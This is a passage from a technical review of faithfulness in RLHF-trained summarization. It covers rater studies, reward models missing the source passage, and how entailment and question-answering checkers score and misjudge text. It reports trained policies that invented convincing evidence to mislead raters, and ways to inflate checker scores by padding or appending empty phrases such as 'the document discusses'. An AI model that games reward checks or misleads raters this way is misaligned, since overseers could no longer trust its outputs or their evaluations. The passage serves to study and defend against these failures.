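Training raised the raters' approval of the models' answers by 9.4 points with the general reward model and 6.0 points with the task-specific one, but the answers were hardly more correct. With the task-specific reward model, the raters' accuracy fell below chance. They used the full three minutes to judge answers from both before and after the models were trained, so they hadn't stopped trying. The starting model sometimes argued for both answers or cited irrelevant evidence, which made its mistakes easy to spot. The trained policies argued consistently for one answer and invented more convincing evidence.

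### What the reward model never received

Wen and colleagues attribute the policies' behavior to flaws in human judgment that the reward models inherited, which would mean the labels were at fault. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found a simpler cause. The reward models received the question, the two answers and the policy's argument, but not the passage, so even perfect labels could not have taught them to tell which answer the passage supports.

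The policy was also at a disadvantage because it received only the beginning of each passage during training. GPT-4o judged that this left out information needed to answer 86–88% of the questions. In a rerun of the original setup, the policy learned to give the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, giving both it and the policy the full passages. They also switched to Llama 3.1 and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they removed the passages again but kept the other changes, the policy learned little beyond guessing, so most of the improvement came from access to the passages.

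The original study's first author told Chandna and colleagues that the omission of the full passages was intentional, because the human judges in the earlier work that supplied the task-specific labels hadn't seen them either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other information. Chandna's group reran only one of the three original setups and did not repeat the human ratings, so it is unknown whether a policy trained with full passages would still mislead raters.

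The ratings are still good evidence that people under time pressure accept well-argued mistakes. The training result is much weaker evidence that faulty labels produce misleading policies, because a reward model that could not see the source passage would have rewarded some wrong answers even with perfect labels. Wen and colleagues also trained policies directly on correctness. Those policies became more accurate, and raters' acceptance of wrong answers rose much less. This confirms that the imperfect reward mattered, but the imperfection could have come from the labels or from the missing passage.

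### Leaving the source unopened

Many systems now link to their sources, but raters can ignore the links. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023), crowdworkers rated four search systems' answers to 1,450 queries. They rated fluency and usefulness before checking the citations.

| System | Fluency (1–5) | Usefulness (1–5) | Sentences fully supported by their citations | Citations that support their sentence |
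|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 4.40 | 4.34 | 58.7% | 89.5% |
| NeevaAI | 4.43 | 4.48 | 67.6% | 72.0% |
| perplexity.ai | 4.51 | 4.56 | 68.7% | 72.7% |
| YouChat | 4.59 | 4.62 | 11.1% | 63.6% |

YouChat got the highest ratings for both fluency and usefulness, although its citations fully supported only one sentence in nine. Across the four systems, average citation accuracy had a correlation of −0.96 with average usefulness and about −0.84 with average fluency. Four systems are too few to establish a general rule, and a correlation between averages doesn't show that a given system's less accurate answers seem more useful. But the ratings people gave before checking the citations would clearly have been a poor guide to whether the citations supported the text.

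People outside such studies seldom check cited sources. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analyzed browsing by 900 US adults in March 2025. Only about 1% of visits to pages with an AI Overview, Google's generated summary, led to a click on a source it cited. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), participants rated a chatbot's answers to their own questions and checked the citations for 9.8% of the answers that had any.

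These rates may underestimate how often paid raters check, since someone looking up a film's running time has little reason to. But in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), Ouyang and Narechania asked 12 students to evaluate the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems, and even the system with the most engagement had a click rate of only about 12%. Average rates can also hide large differences between people. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 82 participants consulted sources outside the AI system for all six of their questions, and 63 did so for none. The faithfulness of a set of labels may therefore depend heavily on whom a developer recruits.

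Citations can raise ratings even when raters don't open them. In a randomized experiment with 4,927 US participants, Li and Aral (*Human Trust in AI Search*, 2025) found that reference links made people trust generated answers more, and that broken or invented links increased trust as much as valid ones. Ding and colleagues, however, found that people trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones, but more than answers with none.

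For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes on pairs of answers from models with web search. In roughly 800 of the conversations, a language model labeled each citation as supporting its claim, contradicting it or irrelevant. They added the counts of each type to a Bradley–Terry model of the votes. Irrelevant citations predicted votes almost as strongly as supporting ones, with coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29, and contradicting citations had no significant effect. These are correlations, and users also favored longer answers, which have room for more citations. Still, this is the most direct evidence that ordinary preference labels can fail to reflect whether sources support an answer, because a developer could train a reward model on these votes.

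*When Should I Trust This?* (2026) describes an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people who checked the sources were better at deciding when to rely on an AI system's answer, but still sometimes relied on wrong answers.

### Preferring other qualities

A rater can also have good reasons to prefer a less faithful answer. Liu and colleagues suspect copying explains their negative correlation. Systems whose sentences closely matched the cited pages had more accurate citations, but copied text doesn't always answer the question. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied accurate statements about biological evolution. Output C, which is also copied, has a milder form of this problem. But Liu's raters rated usefulness before checking the citations, so they weren't knowingly accepting errors in exchange for better answers.

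Hosking and colleagues had a separate group rate overall quality from 1 to 5, by whatever criteria they liked, and estimated how much each kind of error lowered the rating. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, and factual errors and inconsistency lowered it much less. The raters may have cared less about these errors, or they may not have noticed them. Errors and scores were more closely related among raters who had to look for specific errors before scoring quality, which suggests that noticing matters. We would expect part of that closer relationship anyway, because a rater who misses an error will neither mark it nor lower the score for it.

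Experts seem to value citations that support the text more than the public does. *SciArena* (2025) collected researchers' votes on answers to scientific questions and found a clear preference for such citations, unlike in Search Arena. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 12,249 of these votes. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points, while the same increase in the diversity of citations raised it by 1.8 points. In a smaller dataset, experts also penalized citations that didn't match the reference list, but a reader can spot such a mismatch without opening a source.

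None of these studies pointed out an unsupported claim to raters and then asked whether they still preferred the answer containing it. The evidence that raters knowingly accept unfaithful text is therefore limited, and much weaker than the evidence that they don't check, or check and miss errors.

### Newer systems

The error rates from 2023 and 2024 are out of date. Liu and colleagues tested the first generation of AI search products, and Wen and colleagues used a small model far behind current ones. Even the 2026 papers on clicking use data from 2025. But raters' habits probably change more slowly than models do, and better models may make checking less rewarding, since a rater who has found nothing wrong in twenty answers has less reason to examine the next one.

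Human ratings contain less information about errors when errors are rare. In *The Coverage Illusion* (2026), three people rated 100 answers from a deployed question-answering system. Their faithfulness ratings averaged 4.78 out of 5, with almost no variation. Either nearly all the answers were faithful or the raters missed the problems. In both cases, a reward model would learn little about faithfulness from such ratings.

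A rating for a whole text can also obscure an error in one sentence. *Averaging Bias* (2026) argues that human faithfulness labels do not reliably show whether an individual sentence is faithful. Labeling each sentence separately is slower, and *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) reports that finding the relevant evidence in the source takes the most time. For *MEMERAG* (2025), a benchmark of answers based on retrieved passages, raters judged each sentence by following a flow chart. This and other changes to the guidelines raised an agreement statistic to 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement. High agreement does not guarantee accuracy, because raters may all miss the same error.

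### Fitting the labels perfectly

Suppose labelers who don't check the Leeds source prefer Output A to Output B 65% of the time because A has more detail, and labelers who do check always prefer the faithful output. Under the altered source, which mentions 1,200 jobs, the faithful output is A. If a reward model fits these labels perfectly, the difference between its rewards for A and B equals the log-odds that labelers prefer A to B.

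| Labelers who check | Prefer A, original source | A's lead in reward | Prefer A, altered source | A's lead in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 0.62 | 65% | 0.62 |
| 20% | 52% | 0.08 | 72% | 0.94 |
| 50% | 32.5% | −0.73 | 82.5% | 1.55 |

If no labelers check the outputs against the source, changing the source doesn't change their preference, so the perfect reward model for this pair ignores the source. If 20% check, the perfect reward model uses the source, since A's lead shrinks from 0.94 to 0.08 when A is unfaithful, but it still ranks A first. More than 23% of labelers have to check before B ranks first under the original source.

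Training then magnifies the narrow lead. With a KL coefficient of 0.05, a lead of 0.08 multiplies the odds of A over B by about five, even though the labelers were almost evenly split.

Remedies for faulty learning can't correct this. AttnRM and reordered training may bring a reward model closer to its labels, but this model already matches them. More labels from the same people would only measure the same preference more precisely. The model would score as well on held-out comparisons as any reward model could. It would probably also pass tests with random prompts, since labelers reliably reject mismatched responses.

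A developer therefore has to change how people produce the labels, or add a signal that doesn't depend on their overall preference. Placing the source next to the output helps when raters don't open links, but raters in the studies by Hosking, Wen and their colleagues missed errors even with the text in view. Requiring raters to identify the passage that supports each sentence would make it harder for them to skip the search, and a separate faithfulness score would stop extra detail from making up for an unsupported claim.

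## How entailment and question-answering checks score a text

Entailment checks and QA checks both compare the output's claims with the source. Developers can build either one without asking people which summary they prefer, so the signal it provides doesn't depend on labelers' overall preferences.

### Comparing the whole output with the whole source

Entailment is a relation between two texts, a premise and a hypothesis. In the standard task, called natural language inference, a classifier assigns probabilities to three labels: the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). To check faithfulness, a developer uses the source as the premise and the output as the hypothesis. The right label for Output A is neutral, because the Leeds source neither confirms nor rules out a second round of cuts. Many checks merge the neutral and contradiction labels into "unsupported",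 because both kinds of output are unfaithful.

Roit and colleagues use the simplest version, comparing the whole summary with the whole source in a single call. Their classifier outputs the character 1 for "entailed" and 0 for "not entailed", and the reward is the logarithm of the probability of 1. The policy receives this reward at the token that ends the summary. The Leeds outputs might score as follows, using invented probabilities.

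| Output | Probability of "entailed" | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.06 | −2.81 |
| B | 0.85 | −0.16 |
| C | 0.99 | −0.01 |
| D | 0.97 | −0.03 |

The check clearly separates A from the three faithful outputs. It also scores C and D slightly higher than B, since a classifier can assign a higher probability to a copied or vague sentence than to one that requires arithmetic. Because of the logarithm, fixing clear failures increases the policy's reward the most. Raising the probability from 0.01 to 0.10 adds 2.3 points, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.99 adds only 0.1.

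Small score differences between outputs that pass the check can still affect what the model learns. Roit and colleagues multiply the entailment reward by 1 − α and the KL term by α, so α = 0.1 corresponds to a KL coefficient β of 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. Under the optimal policy for that β, C's lead of 0.15 over B would multiply the odds of C against B by about four. Training on this score would therefore favor copying, even though both summaries pass the check.

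### Comparing sentences

Most entailment datasets consist of sentence pairs, and classifiers trained on them can do badly on long documents. In an example from *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021), a classifier gave a probability of 0.91 that a four-sentence document entailed a three-sentence summary, although nothing in the document supported the summary's last sentence.

SummaC splits both texts into sentences and runs the classifier on every pair. For the same example, it produces these entailment probabilities:

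| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Document sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Highest | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

SummaC-ZS, the simpler version of SummaC, averages each summary sentence's highest probability, which gives 0.67. Without the third sentence, the summary would score 0.985.

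The highest value in a column can be a fluke, so a second version, SummaC-Conv, uses the whole column. It counts how many probabilities fall into each of 50 equal ranges and learns how much weight to give each range. On six summarization datasets, this raised balanced accuracy from 72.1% to 74.4%. Balanced accuracy averages the share of supported texts that a check accepts and the share of unsupported texts that it rejects, so guessing gives 50%.

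Scoring sentence pairs can penalize a summary that combines facts from different source sentences. Output B takes the job cuts from one Leeds sentence and the managers' explanation from the other, so neither sentence alone entails it. Its score might fall from 0.85 to, say, 0.30, and a check with a threshold of 0.5 would reject it. Laban and colleagues recognized this problem and also tried blocks of two neighboring sentences, which brought SummaC-Conv to 74.7%. One such block would contain the entire Leeds source.

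AlignScore uses longer chunks of the source. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, describe it as an alignment model fine-tuned on diverse tasks and combined with a strategy for splitting texts and aggregating scores. It scores each output sentence against every chunk, keeps the sentence's best score, and averages these best scores. A chunk that contains both Leeds sentences can support all of Output B.

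### Taking the mean or the minimum

A check that scores sentences separately needs a rule for combining the scores, and the rule changes what a policy can gain from each edit. Suppose that Output A were three sentences: "The Leeds plant shed 120 jobs in March. It was the second round of cuts in a year. Managers blamed energy prices." With invented scores of 0.98, 0.05 and 0.99, the two most common rules give:

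| Version | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Three sentences as written | 0.67 | 0.05 |
| With one more supported sentence (0.99) | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| With seven more supported sentences (0.99 each) | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Without the sentence about a second round | 0.985 | 0.98 |

Under the mean, deleting the unsupported sentence is still the best edit. But the policy may gain reward by keeping it, for instance if the total reward includes a preference model that scores extra detail highly. Padding the summary then reduces the penalty for keeping the sentence, from 0.31 points in a three-sentence summary to 0.09 in a ten-sentence one.

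Adding supported sentences can't raise the minimum, but a single mistaken low score from the classifier can lower the score of the whole text. Suppose a classifier wrongly gives a low score to 10% of supported sentences, independently of one another. The minimum would then reject 27% of faithful three-sentence summaries and 65% of faithful ten-sentence ones. A policy could avoid these false alarms by writing less, and Output D is the extreme case.

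Laban and colleagues found that the mean classified finished summaries better than the minimum did, with a balanced accuracy of 72.1% versus 68.8%. This doesn't show which is the better reward, because nobody had written those summaries to exploit the averaging.

### Checking claims

*MiniCheck* (2024) introduced a set of small models, also called MiniCheck, that treat each output sentence as a claim and compare it with each source document as a whole. A claim's final score is its highest across the documents, and the claim counts as supported if that score is above 0.5. This assumes that one document contains all the evidence for a claim, so a sentence that draws on two articles could fail even if the two articles together support all of it.

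One sentence can make several claims. In an example from the paper, a summary sentence reports that some airlines consider weather and labor problems beyond their control, but that experts disagree. It makes four claims, one for each group's view of each problem. One of the four is unsupported, because the expert in the source agreed that weather is beyond the airlines' control.

GPT-4 created training data to teach a small model to catch this. For each fact in a claim, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that support the fact only in combination, and then a document containing all these sentences. It then wrote another document with one of the sentences left out, so the same claim is supported by one document and unsupported by a very similar one. Other training examples came from real documents with sentences removed.

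Preference datasets usually lack pairs in which the same claim is supported by one document but not by another. A classifier that ignores the document can't fit such pairs. FactCC, an older check, learned from artificial errors made by altering the claim. If an alteration leaves a trace in the wording, a classifier can learn to recognize that trace without using the document. *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* (Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto, 2022) reports that FactCC's training summaries were transformed source sentences, and that its scores correlate more strongly with copying than with human ratings.

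Splitting sentences into separate facts brought no consistent gain in *MiniCheck*'s tests. GPT-4's balanced accuracy rose by 0.3 points, and that of the best MiniCheck model fell by 1.4. Splitting also multiplied the cost by two to four, the typical number of facts in a claim. It does show which fact failed, whereas MiniCheck normally gives only a verdict on the whole sentence.

Sentences also lose their context when a check scores them alone. For example, "It was the second round of cuts in a year" doesn't name the plant. The researchers had GPT-4 rewrite such claims to stand on their own, which changed 11% to 57% of the claims, depending on the dataset. This did not improve average accuracy either, perhaps because models can often infer what a pronoun refers to when they have the right document.

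### Asking a judge directly

A developer can also give a judge the source and a claim and ask whether the source supports it. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) did this with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The prompt told the model to use only the evidence and to mark a claim as unsupported if any important part was missing, contradicted, embellished or wrong in its numbers or dates. The model had to answer with a single label.

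They compared it with Jev, a commercial "decision model", which returns a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. Both checked the same 495 claims.

| | GPT-6 Astra | Jev |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Unsupported claims accepted | 14.1% | 23.2% |
| Cost per 1,000 claims | $8.93 | $0.05 |

Jev and GPT-6 Astra have statistically indistinguishable accuracies, but Jev accepts many more unsupported claims and offsets these errors by rejecting fewer supported ones. The difference in cost matters in training, where scoring 100,000 outputs with five claims each would cost about $4,500 with GPT-6 Astra and $24 with Jev. Do Rosario and Atef also tried sending only some of the claims to GPT-6 Astra. This cut the cost to $2.92 per thousand claims with about the same accuracy, though choosing those claims at random worked as well as choosing the ones where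 Jev's confidence was lowest.

OpenAI doesn't provide token probabilities for GPT-6 Astra, so a developer gets only a yes or a no for each claim. A yes/no reward gives GRPO no training signal when every output in a group gets the same verdict. Its advantage is that it doesn't favor one accepted output over another. Jev's probabilities would, and the theory shows that this can push a policy into a blind spot.

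### Turning the output into questions

FEQA is a QA check that Durmus, He and Diab (2020), in *FEQA*, built from a question writer and a question answerer. It scores a sentence in four steps:

1. It selects names and noun phrases in the sentence and treats each as an expected answer.
2. A language model turns the sentence into a question with that answer. For example, "Sally was born in 1958" becomes "When was Sally born?"
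3. A reading-comprehension model looks for the answer in the source. Some versions of this model can also return that there is no answer.
4. The check compares the two answers and averages the results over all questions.

In one of the paper's examples, a summary says the footballers Dean Marney and Steven Reid could return from injury, but the source names Ross Wallace and Reid. When the model is asked who could return alongside Reid, it finds "Ross Wallace" in the source, and the mismatch with "Dean Marney" shows exactly which phrase in the summary is wrong.

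FEQA compares answers with a word-overlap measure called F1. F1 is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both answers, usually ignoring "a", "an" and "the". Without "the", "Donald Trump" has two words and "the President of the United States Donald Trump" has six. They share two words, so their F1 is 4/8, or 0.5, although both answers are right.

QAGS, from Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, answers each question twice, once from the summary and once from the source. In symbols, for a source X and a summary Y, the ideal score is

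score = average over questions Q written from Y of D(answer to Q from X, answer to Q from Y)

where D measures how similar the answers are. In practice, QAGS selects ten phrases and generates ten candidate questions for each. It then discards duplicates, very short questions and questions without an answer, and keeps the 20 most probable of the rest. On one set of news summaries, the correlation with human ratings was 0.42 with five questions, 0.55 with 20 and 0.58 with 50. The QAGS paper also points out that a "summary" consisting of the entire source would get the maximum score.

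### Questions about the Leeds summaries

The questions in this invented example are ones that such a check might generate from Outputs A and B.

| Output | Question | Answer in the output | Answer in the source | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Which plant shed jobs? | the Leeds plant | the Leeds plant | 1 |
| A | How many jobs did it shed? | 120 | 120 | 1 |
| A | When did it shed them? | March | March | 1 |
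| A | What did managers blame? | energy prices | energy prices | 1 |
| A | Which round of cuts in a year was it? | second | no answer | 0 |
| B | Where is the plant? | Leeds | Leeds | 1 |
| B | When did it lose jobs? | March | March | 1 |
| B | What share of its jobs did it lose? | more than one in eight | 120 of its 900 | 0 |
| B | What did managers blame? | the cost of energy | energy prices | 0.4 |

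If the question writer skips the phrase about a second round, Output A scores a perfect 1.00. With a question about that phrase, it still scores 0.80, while the faithful Output B scores only 0.60. Better questions alone would therefore not rank B above A, because the way answers are compared is also flawed.

Output C would score 1.00, since every answer is a phrase from the source. Output D is faithful but may not pass. The question "What made changes?" gets the answers "the plant" and "the Leeds plant", for an F1 of 0.67. "What did the plant make?" has no answer in the source, so it scores 0, and the average is 0.33. A vague word like "changes" can be true to the source without matching any phrase in it.

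*Q²* (2021), a check for dialogue, generates questions, answers them, and uses an entailment model to compare the answers by meaning. The entailment model should match "the cost of energy" with "energy prices", which would raise Output B's score to 0.75. The score would reach 1.00 if the model also recognized that 120 of 900 is more than one in eight.

### Questions taken from the source

None of these checks penalizes omissions. If a summary omits the managers, a question-answering check generates no question about them, and an entailment classifier has no sentence about them to reject. QuestEval, which Laban and colleagues describe and test, addresses this by generating two sets of questions, one from the summary to measure faithfulness and one from the source to measure coverage.

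Suppose that it draws five questions from the Leeds source: how many jobs the plant cut, how many it had, when it cut them, who gave a reason and what they blamed. Using word overlap to compare the answers, the coverage scores would be:

| Output | Questions from the output | Questions from the source |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 or 1.00 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| C | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| D | 0.33 | 0.00 |

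Coverage gives Output D a low score and takes points from Output C for leaving out the managers. But it doesn't put B ahead of A. Output A repeats the figure of 120, while B expresses the figures as a fraction, so A leads on both measures. Questions drawn from the source also can't penalize the invented second round, because the source never mentions one. A developer who added this coverage score to improve thin summaries could end up rewarding exact wording as well as important content.

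### The checks as reward components

The table compares the checks as parts of a reward. The blind spots follow from how each one works.

| Check | Unit scored | Model calls | Locates the error? | Do omissions cost anything? | Expected blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-text entailment | Whole output | One | No | No | One wrong detail in a long, mostly supported text |
| SummaC | Output sentence | One per pair of source and output sentences | To the sentence | No | Unsupported sentences diluted by padding |
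| AlignScore | Output sentence | One per pair of source chunk and output sentence | To the sentence | No | Unsupported sentences diluted by padding |
| MiniCheck | Claim, usually a sentence | One per claim and document | To the sentence | No | One unsupported fact in a sentence with several |
| Judge asked directly | Claim or whole output | One per claim or output | To the claim, if asked separately | Only if the prompt asks about them | Claims that the judge believes for other reasons |
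| FEQA, QAGS, Q² | Answer to a question | At least two per question | To the phrase | No | Errors that no question covers |
| QuestEval | Answers to two sets of questions | At least two per question, for both sets | To the phrase | Yes | Unsupported extras, if no question covers them |

Every entailment check here also fails to penalize vague and copied text like Outputs D and C, which is faithful but may be a poor summary. Ramprasad and Wallace also found that adding sentences with no content could raise a text's score on several checks.

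Locating the error is useful in reinforcement learning because a developer could then penalize only the eight words about a second round instead of all of Output A. QA checks locate errors most precisely, but they need more model calls. Laban and colleagues timed several checks on one graphics processor, using news articles that averaged 33 sentences. Whole-text entailment processed about 6,200 documents a minute, SummaC about 430, FEQA 34 and QuestEval 23. At those speeds, scoring 100,000 summaries would take about 16 minutes with whole-text entailment, four hours with SummaC and three days with QuestEval. Newer hardware would shorten all these times, but QuestEval would still need many more calls.

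### How accurate current checkers are

Researchers now compare checkers mostly on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark from the MiniCheck team. *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* describes the benchmark's 11 datasets, in which each claim comes with documents and a human yes/no label for whether the documents support it. The main score is the average balanced accuracy across the 11 datasets.

In *MiniCheck*'s 2024 tests on the ten datasets that the benchmark then had, SummaC-ZS scored 67.9%, AlignScore 70.4%, the best MiniCheck model 74.7% and GPT-4 75.3%. QAFactEval, a QA check, scored 66.5%. A year later, *HalluGuard* (2025) reported 77.6% for Qwen3-32B, an open general-purpose model, on all 11 datasets. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, list the leading systems as of mid-November 2026, including their own:

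| System | Average | Multi-sentence news summaries (CNN) | One-sentence news summaries (XSum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 79.5% | 76.5% | 75.0% |
| nimble-v4-max | 79.5% | 67.6% | 78.6% |
| Clef | 79.0% | 67.3% | 75.7% |
| Decider v1.2 | 78.7% | 65.5% | 77.9% |
| Jev 1.13.0 | 78.7% | 67.2% | 75.5% |
| d1-ultra | 78.5% | 63.9% | 77.6% |

Every system is a decision model except GauntletScore, which combines two decision models with a general-purpose frontier model. It splits a claim into parts, checks each part with more than one model, and counts a contradiction only when two models agree. Hobbs and Hinson founded the company that sells GauntletScore, but they released its verdict on each of the 29,320 test claims, so anyone can recompute the score. The score's 95% confidence interval, 78.5% to 80.5%, is wider than the gap between the first and fifth systems, so the averages don't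 establish which system is best.

They also don't show how the errors divide. Hobbs and Hinson tested each of the three component models alone on a sample of 2,992 claims. The last column below applies the theory's formula for accepted outputs, assuming that 35% of claims are unsupported before the check.

| Checker | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims rejected | Balanced accuracy | Unsupported share of accepted claims |
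|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision model A | 89.5% | 67.8% | 78.7% | 16% |
| Decision model B | 89.0% | 66.6% | 77.8% | 17% |
| Frontier model | 79.7% | 79.5% | 79.6% | 12% |
| GauntletScore | 82.5% | 77.5% | 80.0% | 13% |

Decision model A and the frontier model are less than one point apart in balanced accuracy, but model A accepts 32.2% of unsupported claims, compared with 20.5% for the frontier model. In exchange, the frontier model rejects about twice as many supported claims, 20% compared with 10.5%.

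The CNN column is the most relevant to a summary like Output A. Hobbs and Hinson describe the CNN summaries as mostly right with one wrong detail, and the decision models score only 64–68% on them. On the full test set, model A rejected 21 of the 57 unsupported CNN summaries, and GauntletScore rejected 33. GauntletScore got 15 CNN summaries right that model A got wrong, and eight of those depended on checking one sentence at a time. With so few unsupported summaries, GauntletScore's CNN score is uncertain by about seven points either way, but the result is consistent with Laban and colleagues' example of a bad sentence hidden in a good summary.

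GauntletScore is weaker on XSum, where summaries paraphrase heavily. It accepts only 65% of supported summaries, compared with 77% for model A. In a sample of its errors on WiCE, a dataset of Wikipedia claims and their cited sources, most of its own mistakes came from being too strict, such as rejecting a fair paraphrase, or rejecting a claim because the source lacked a trivial detail. A checker this strict would often withhold credit from summaries like Output B if it were used as a reward.

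## Audits of the checks before any training

A benchmark average shows how often a check is wrong, but not which texts it gets wrong. To find that out, researchers hide or alter the source, correct one mistake, or add an empty sentence, and then compare the scores. In all these audits, the texts come from people or from models that nobody had trained against the check.

### Entailment without the source

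An entailment classifier can ignore the source just as a reward model can. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on hypotheses without their premises. It chose the right label for 67% of SNLI, a large entailment dataset, compared with 34% for always guessing the most common label. On MultiNLI, which covers more kinds of text, it got 52–54%, compared with 35% for the same guessing strategy.

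The labels leaked because of how crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses. Each worker read an image caption and wrote one sentence that it entails, one that it contradicts and one that is neutral. Workers often used words like "nobody" or "never" in the contradictions. They made the caption more general for the entailed sentences, for example by replacing "dog" with "animal", and added a plausible detail for the neutral ones, which made those longer. A classifier that learned these patterns would favor Output D, which is short and general, and mark down Output A for its added detail. It would do the same under the altered Leeds source, where Output A is faithful.

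SNLI comes close to the condition under which a response-only scorer can fit its training data perfectly, because workers wrote each hypothesis for a single premise. But not all entailment datasets have this problem. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) tested a model that saw only the hypothesis on ten datasets. It beat always guessing the most common label on six of them, and on one of those six it also beat the best published model that used both texts, 86.6% to 80.6%. On the other four, it did no better than guessing.

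Classifiers that receive both texts also use these shortcuts, but not exclusively. Gururangan and colleagues split SNLI's test set by whether the hypothesis-only classifier had labeled each example correctly. The best of three leading models scored 93.4% on the examples that classifier got right and 72.7% on those it got wrong. Since 72.7% is still far better than guessing, the model must have used the premise as well.

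More recent training data has similar problems. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers can also predict labels from the hypothesis alone when language models write the hypotheses. Classifiers trained this way on one model's data did much better on other models' data than on SNLI, which suggests that text from different language models shares patterns of its own. In *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer a question when the context contained the answer and to abstain otherwise. When the answerable and unanswerable examples came from different datasets, the models could learn to recognize the dataset instead of checking the context.

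A developer can give less weight to training examples that a hypothesis-only model finds easy. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), removing this correction lowered accuracy on SNLI by only 0.2 points. That result is weak evidence about the correction's value, because SNLI's test set contains the same shortcuts as its training set. MiniCheck's training data addresses the shortcuts more directly by including pairs of nearly identical documents.

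### Scores that follow copying

A check can also use the source in a shallow way, by measuring how much the output copies from it. Durmus and colleagues used summaries from 16 systems to compare two older entailment checks with density, the average length of the passages that a summary copies from its article. The checks were FactCC and DAE, which judges each grammatical link between words separately.

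| Check | Correlation with human ratings | Correlation with density |
|---|---|---|
| FactCC | 0.36 | 0.59 |
| DAE | 0.38 | 0.76 |

Density predicted the human ratings about as well as DAE did, and better than FactCC. Similarly, scores from a check of whether dialogue responses fit a supplied text correlated more strongly with density (0.51) than with human judgments (0.37).

A check that follows density can still be right, because copied sentences are usually faithful. But density doesn't help when a check has to compare texts that copy equally little. Durmus and colleagues measured how often each check correctly identified the more faithful of two systems, first for all pairs and then only for systems that copied little and had human ratings above 4.5 out of 5.

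| Measure | All pairs | Faithful systems that copy little |
|---|---|---|
| Density | 81.0% | 40.5% |
| FactCC | 78.9% | 38.3% |
| DAE | 80.4% | 37.9% |
| Adversarially trained check | 85.3% | 59.2% |

Guessing gives 50%. The second group is small and its systems have similar ratings, so 38% doesn't prove that the checks are worse than guessing. But the result gives no sign that the checks can rank these systems, which are the kind developers most need help with.

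The adversarially trained check was trained on FactCC's data alongside a second network that predicted density from the check's internal representation. Training changed the representation to make density harder to predict, and the correlation with density fell to 0.28. An otherwise similar check without the second network ranked only 27.7% of the faithful, low-copying pairs correctly, so the improvement came from the adversarial training and not from a newer base model. However, removing one cue may increase reliance on another, as with reward models corrected for length.

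### Corrections, harmless edits and empty phrases

Ramprasad and Wallace tested a newer group of checks: SummaC-Conv, QuestEval, AlignScore, MiniCheck, UniEval, and GPT-4o-mini as a judge. They first trained a small network to predict human faithfulness labels from surface features such as word overlap. They classed summaries as "easy" if the network predicted the label correctly with high confidence and "hard" if it predicted the wrong label with high confidence, with the uncertain cases in between. Every check did worse on hard summaries than on easy ones, and QuestEval and SummaC-Conv dropped especially sharply. Some of the decline may come from mislabeled summaries, which would tend to end up in the hard group.

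Their next test used unfaithful summaries that annotators had corrected with as few changes as possible. The correction should raise the score, while a paraphrase that keeps the meaning should barely change it. Corrections did not meaningfully raise scores from QuestEval or SummaC-Conv. MiniCheck and UniEval often gave lower scores to harmless rewordings that used a negation, such as changing "mistakenly believed" to "did not realize". For most of the checks, adding a random sentence from the source to an unfaithful summary raised its score considerably, sometimes by more than correcting the error did. The judge was the most reliable. It gave corrected summaries higher scores and was mostly unaffected by harmless changes.

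Ramprasad and Wallace then looked for word pairs that were unusually common in high-scoring summaries and used them to write phrases with no content, such as "the document discusses" and a claim that the summary entails information in the document. On their own, these phrases scored over 0.2 points higher than real summaries on SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck. Appending them to a summary raised its score by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as a factual correction. In one hand-picked example, "The document discusses" raised MiniCheck's score for a claim that water has "structural memory" from 0.005 to 0.49, just below the usual threshold of 0.5. The judge's scores barely changed.

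### Questions that repeat the error

Question-answering (QA) checks are supposed to show which phrase in a summary is wrong. Kamoi, Goyal and Durrett (2022) tested this in *Shortcomings of Question Answering Based Factuality Frameworks for Error Localization*, using summaries in which annotators had marked the words that were wrong. QuestEval and QAFactEval did worse than a trivial rule that flags important words if they don't appear in the source.

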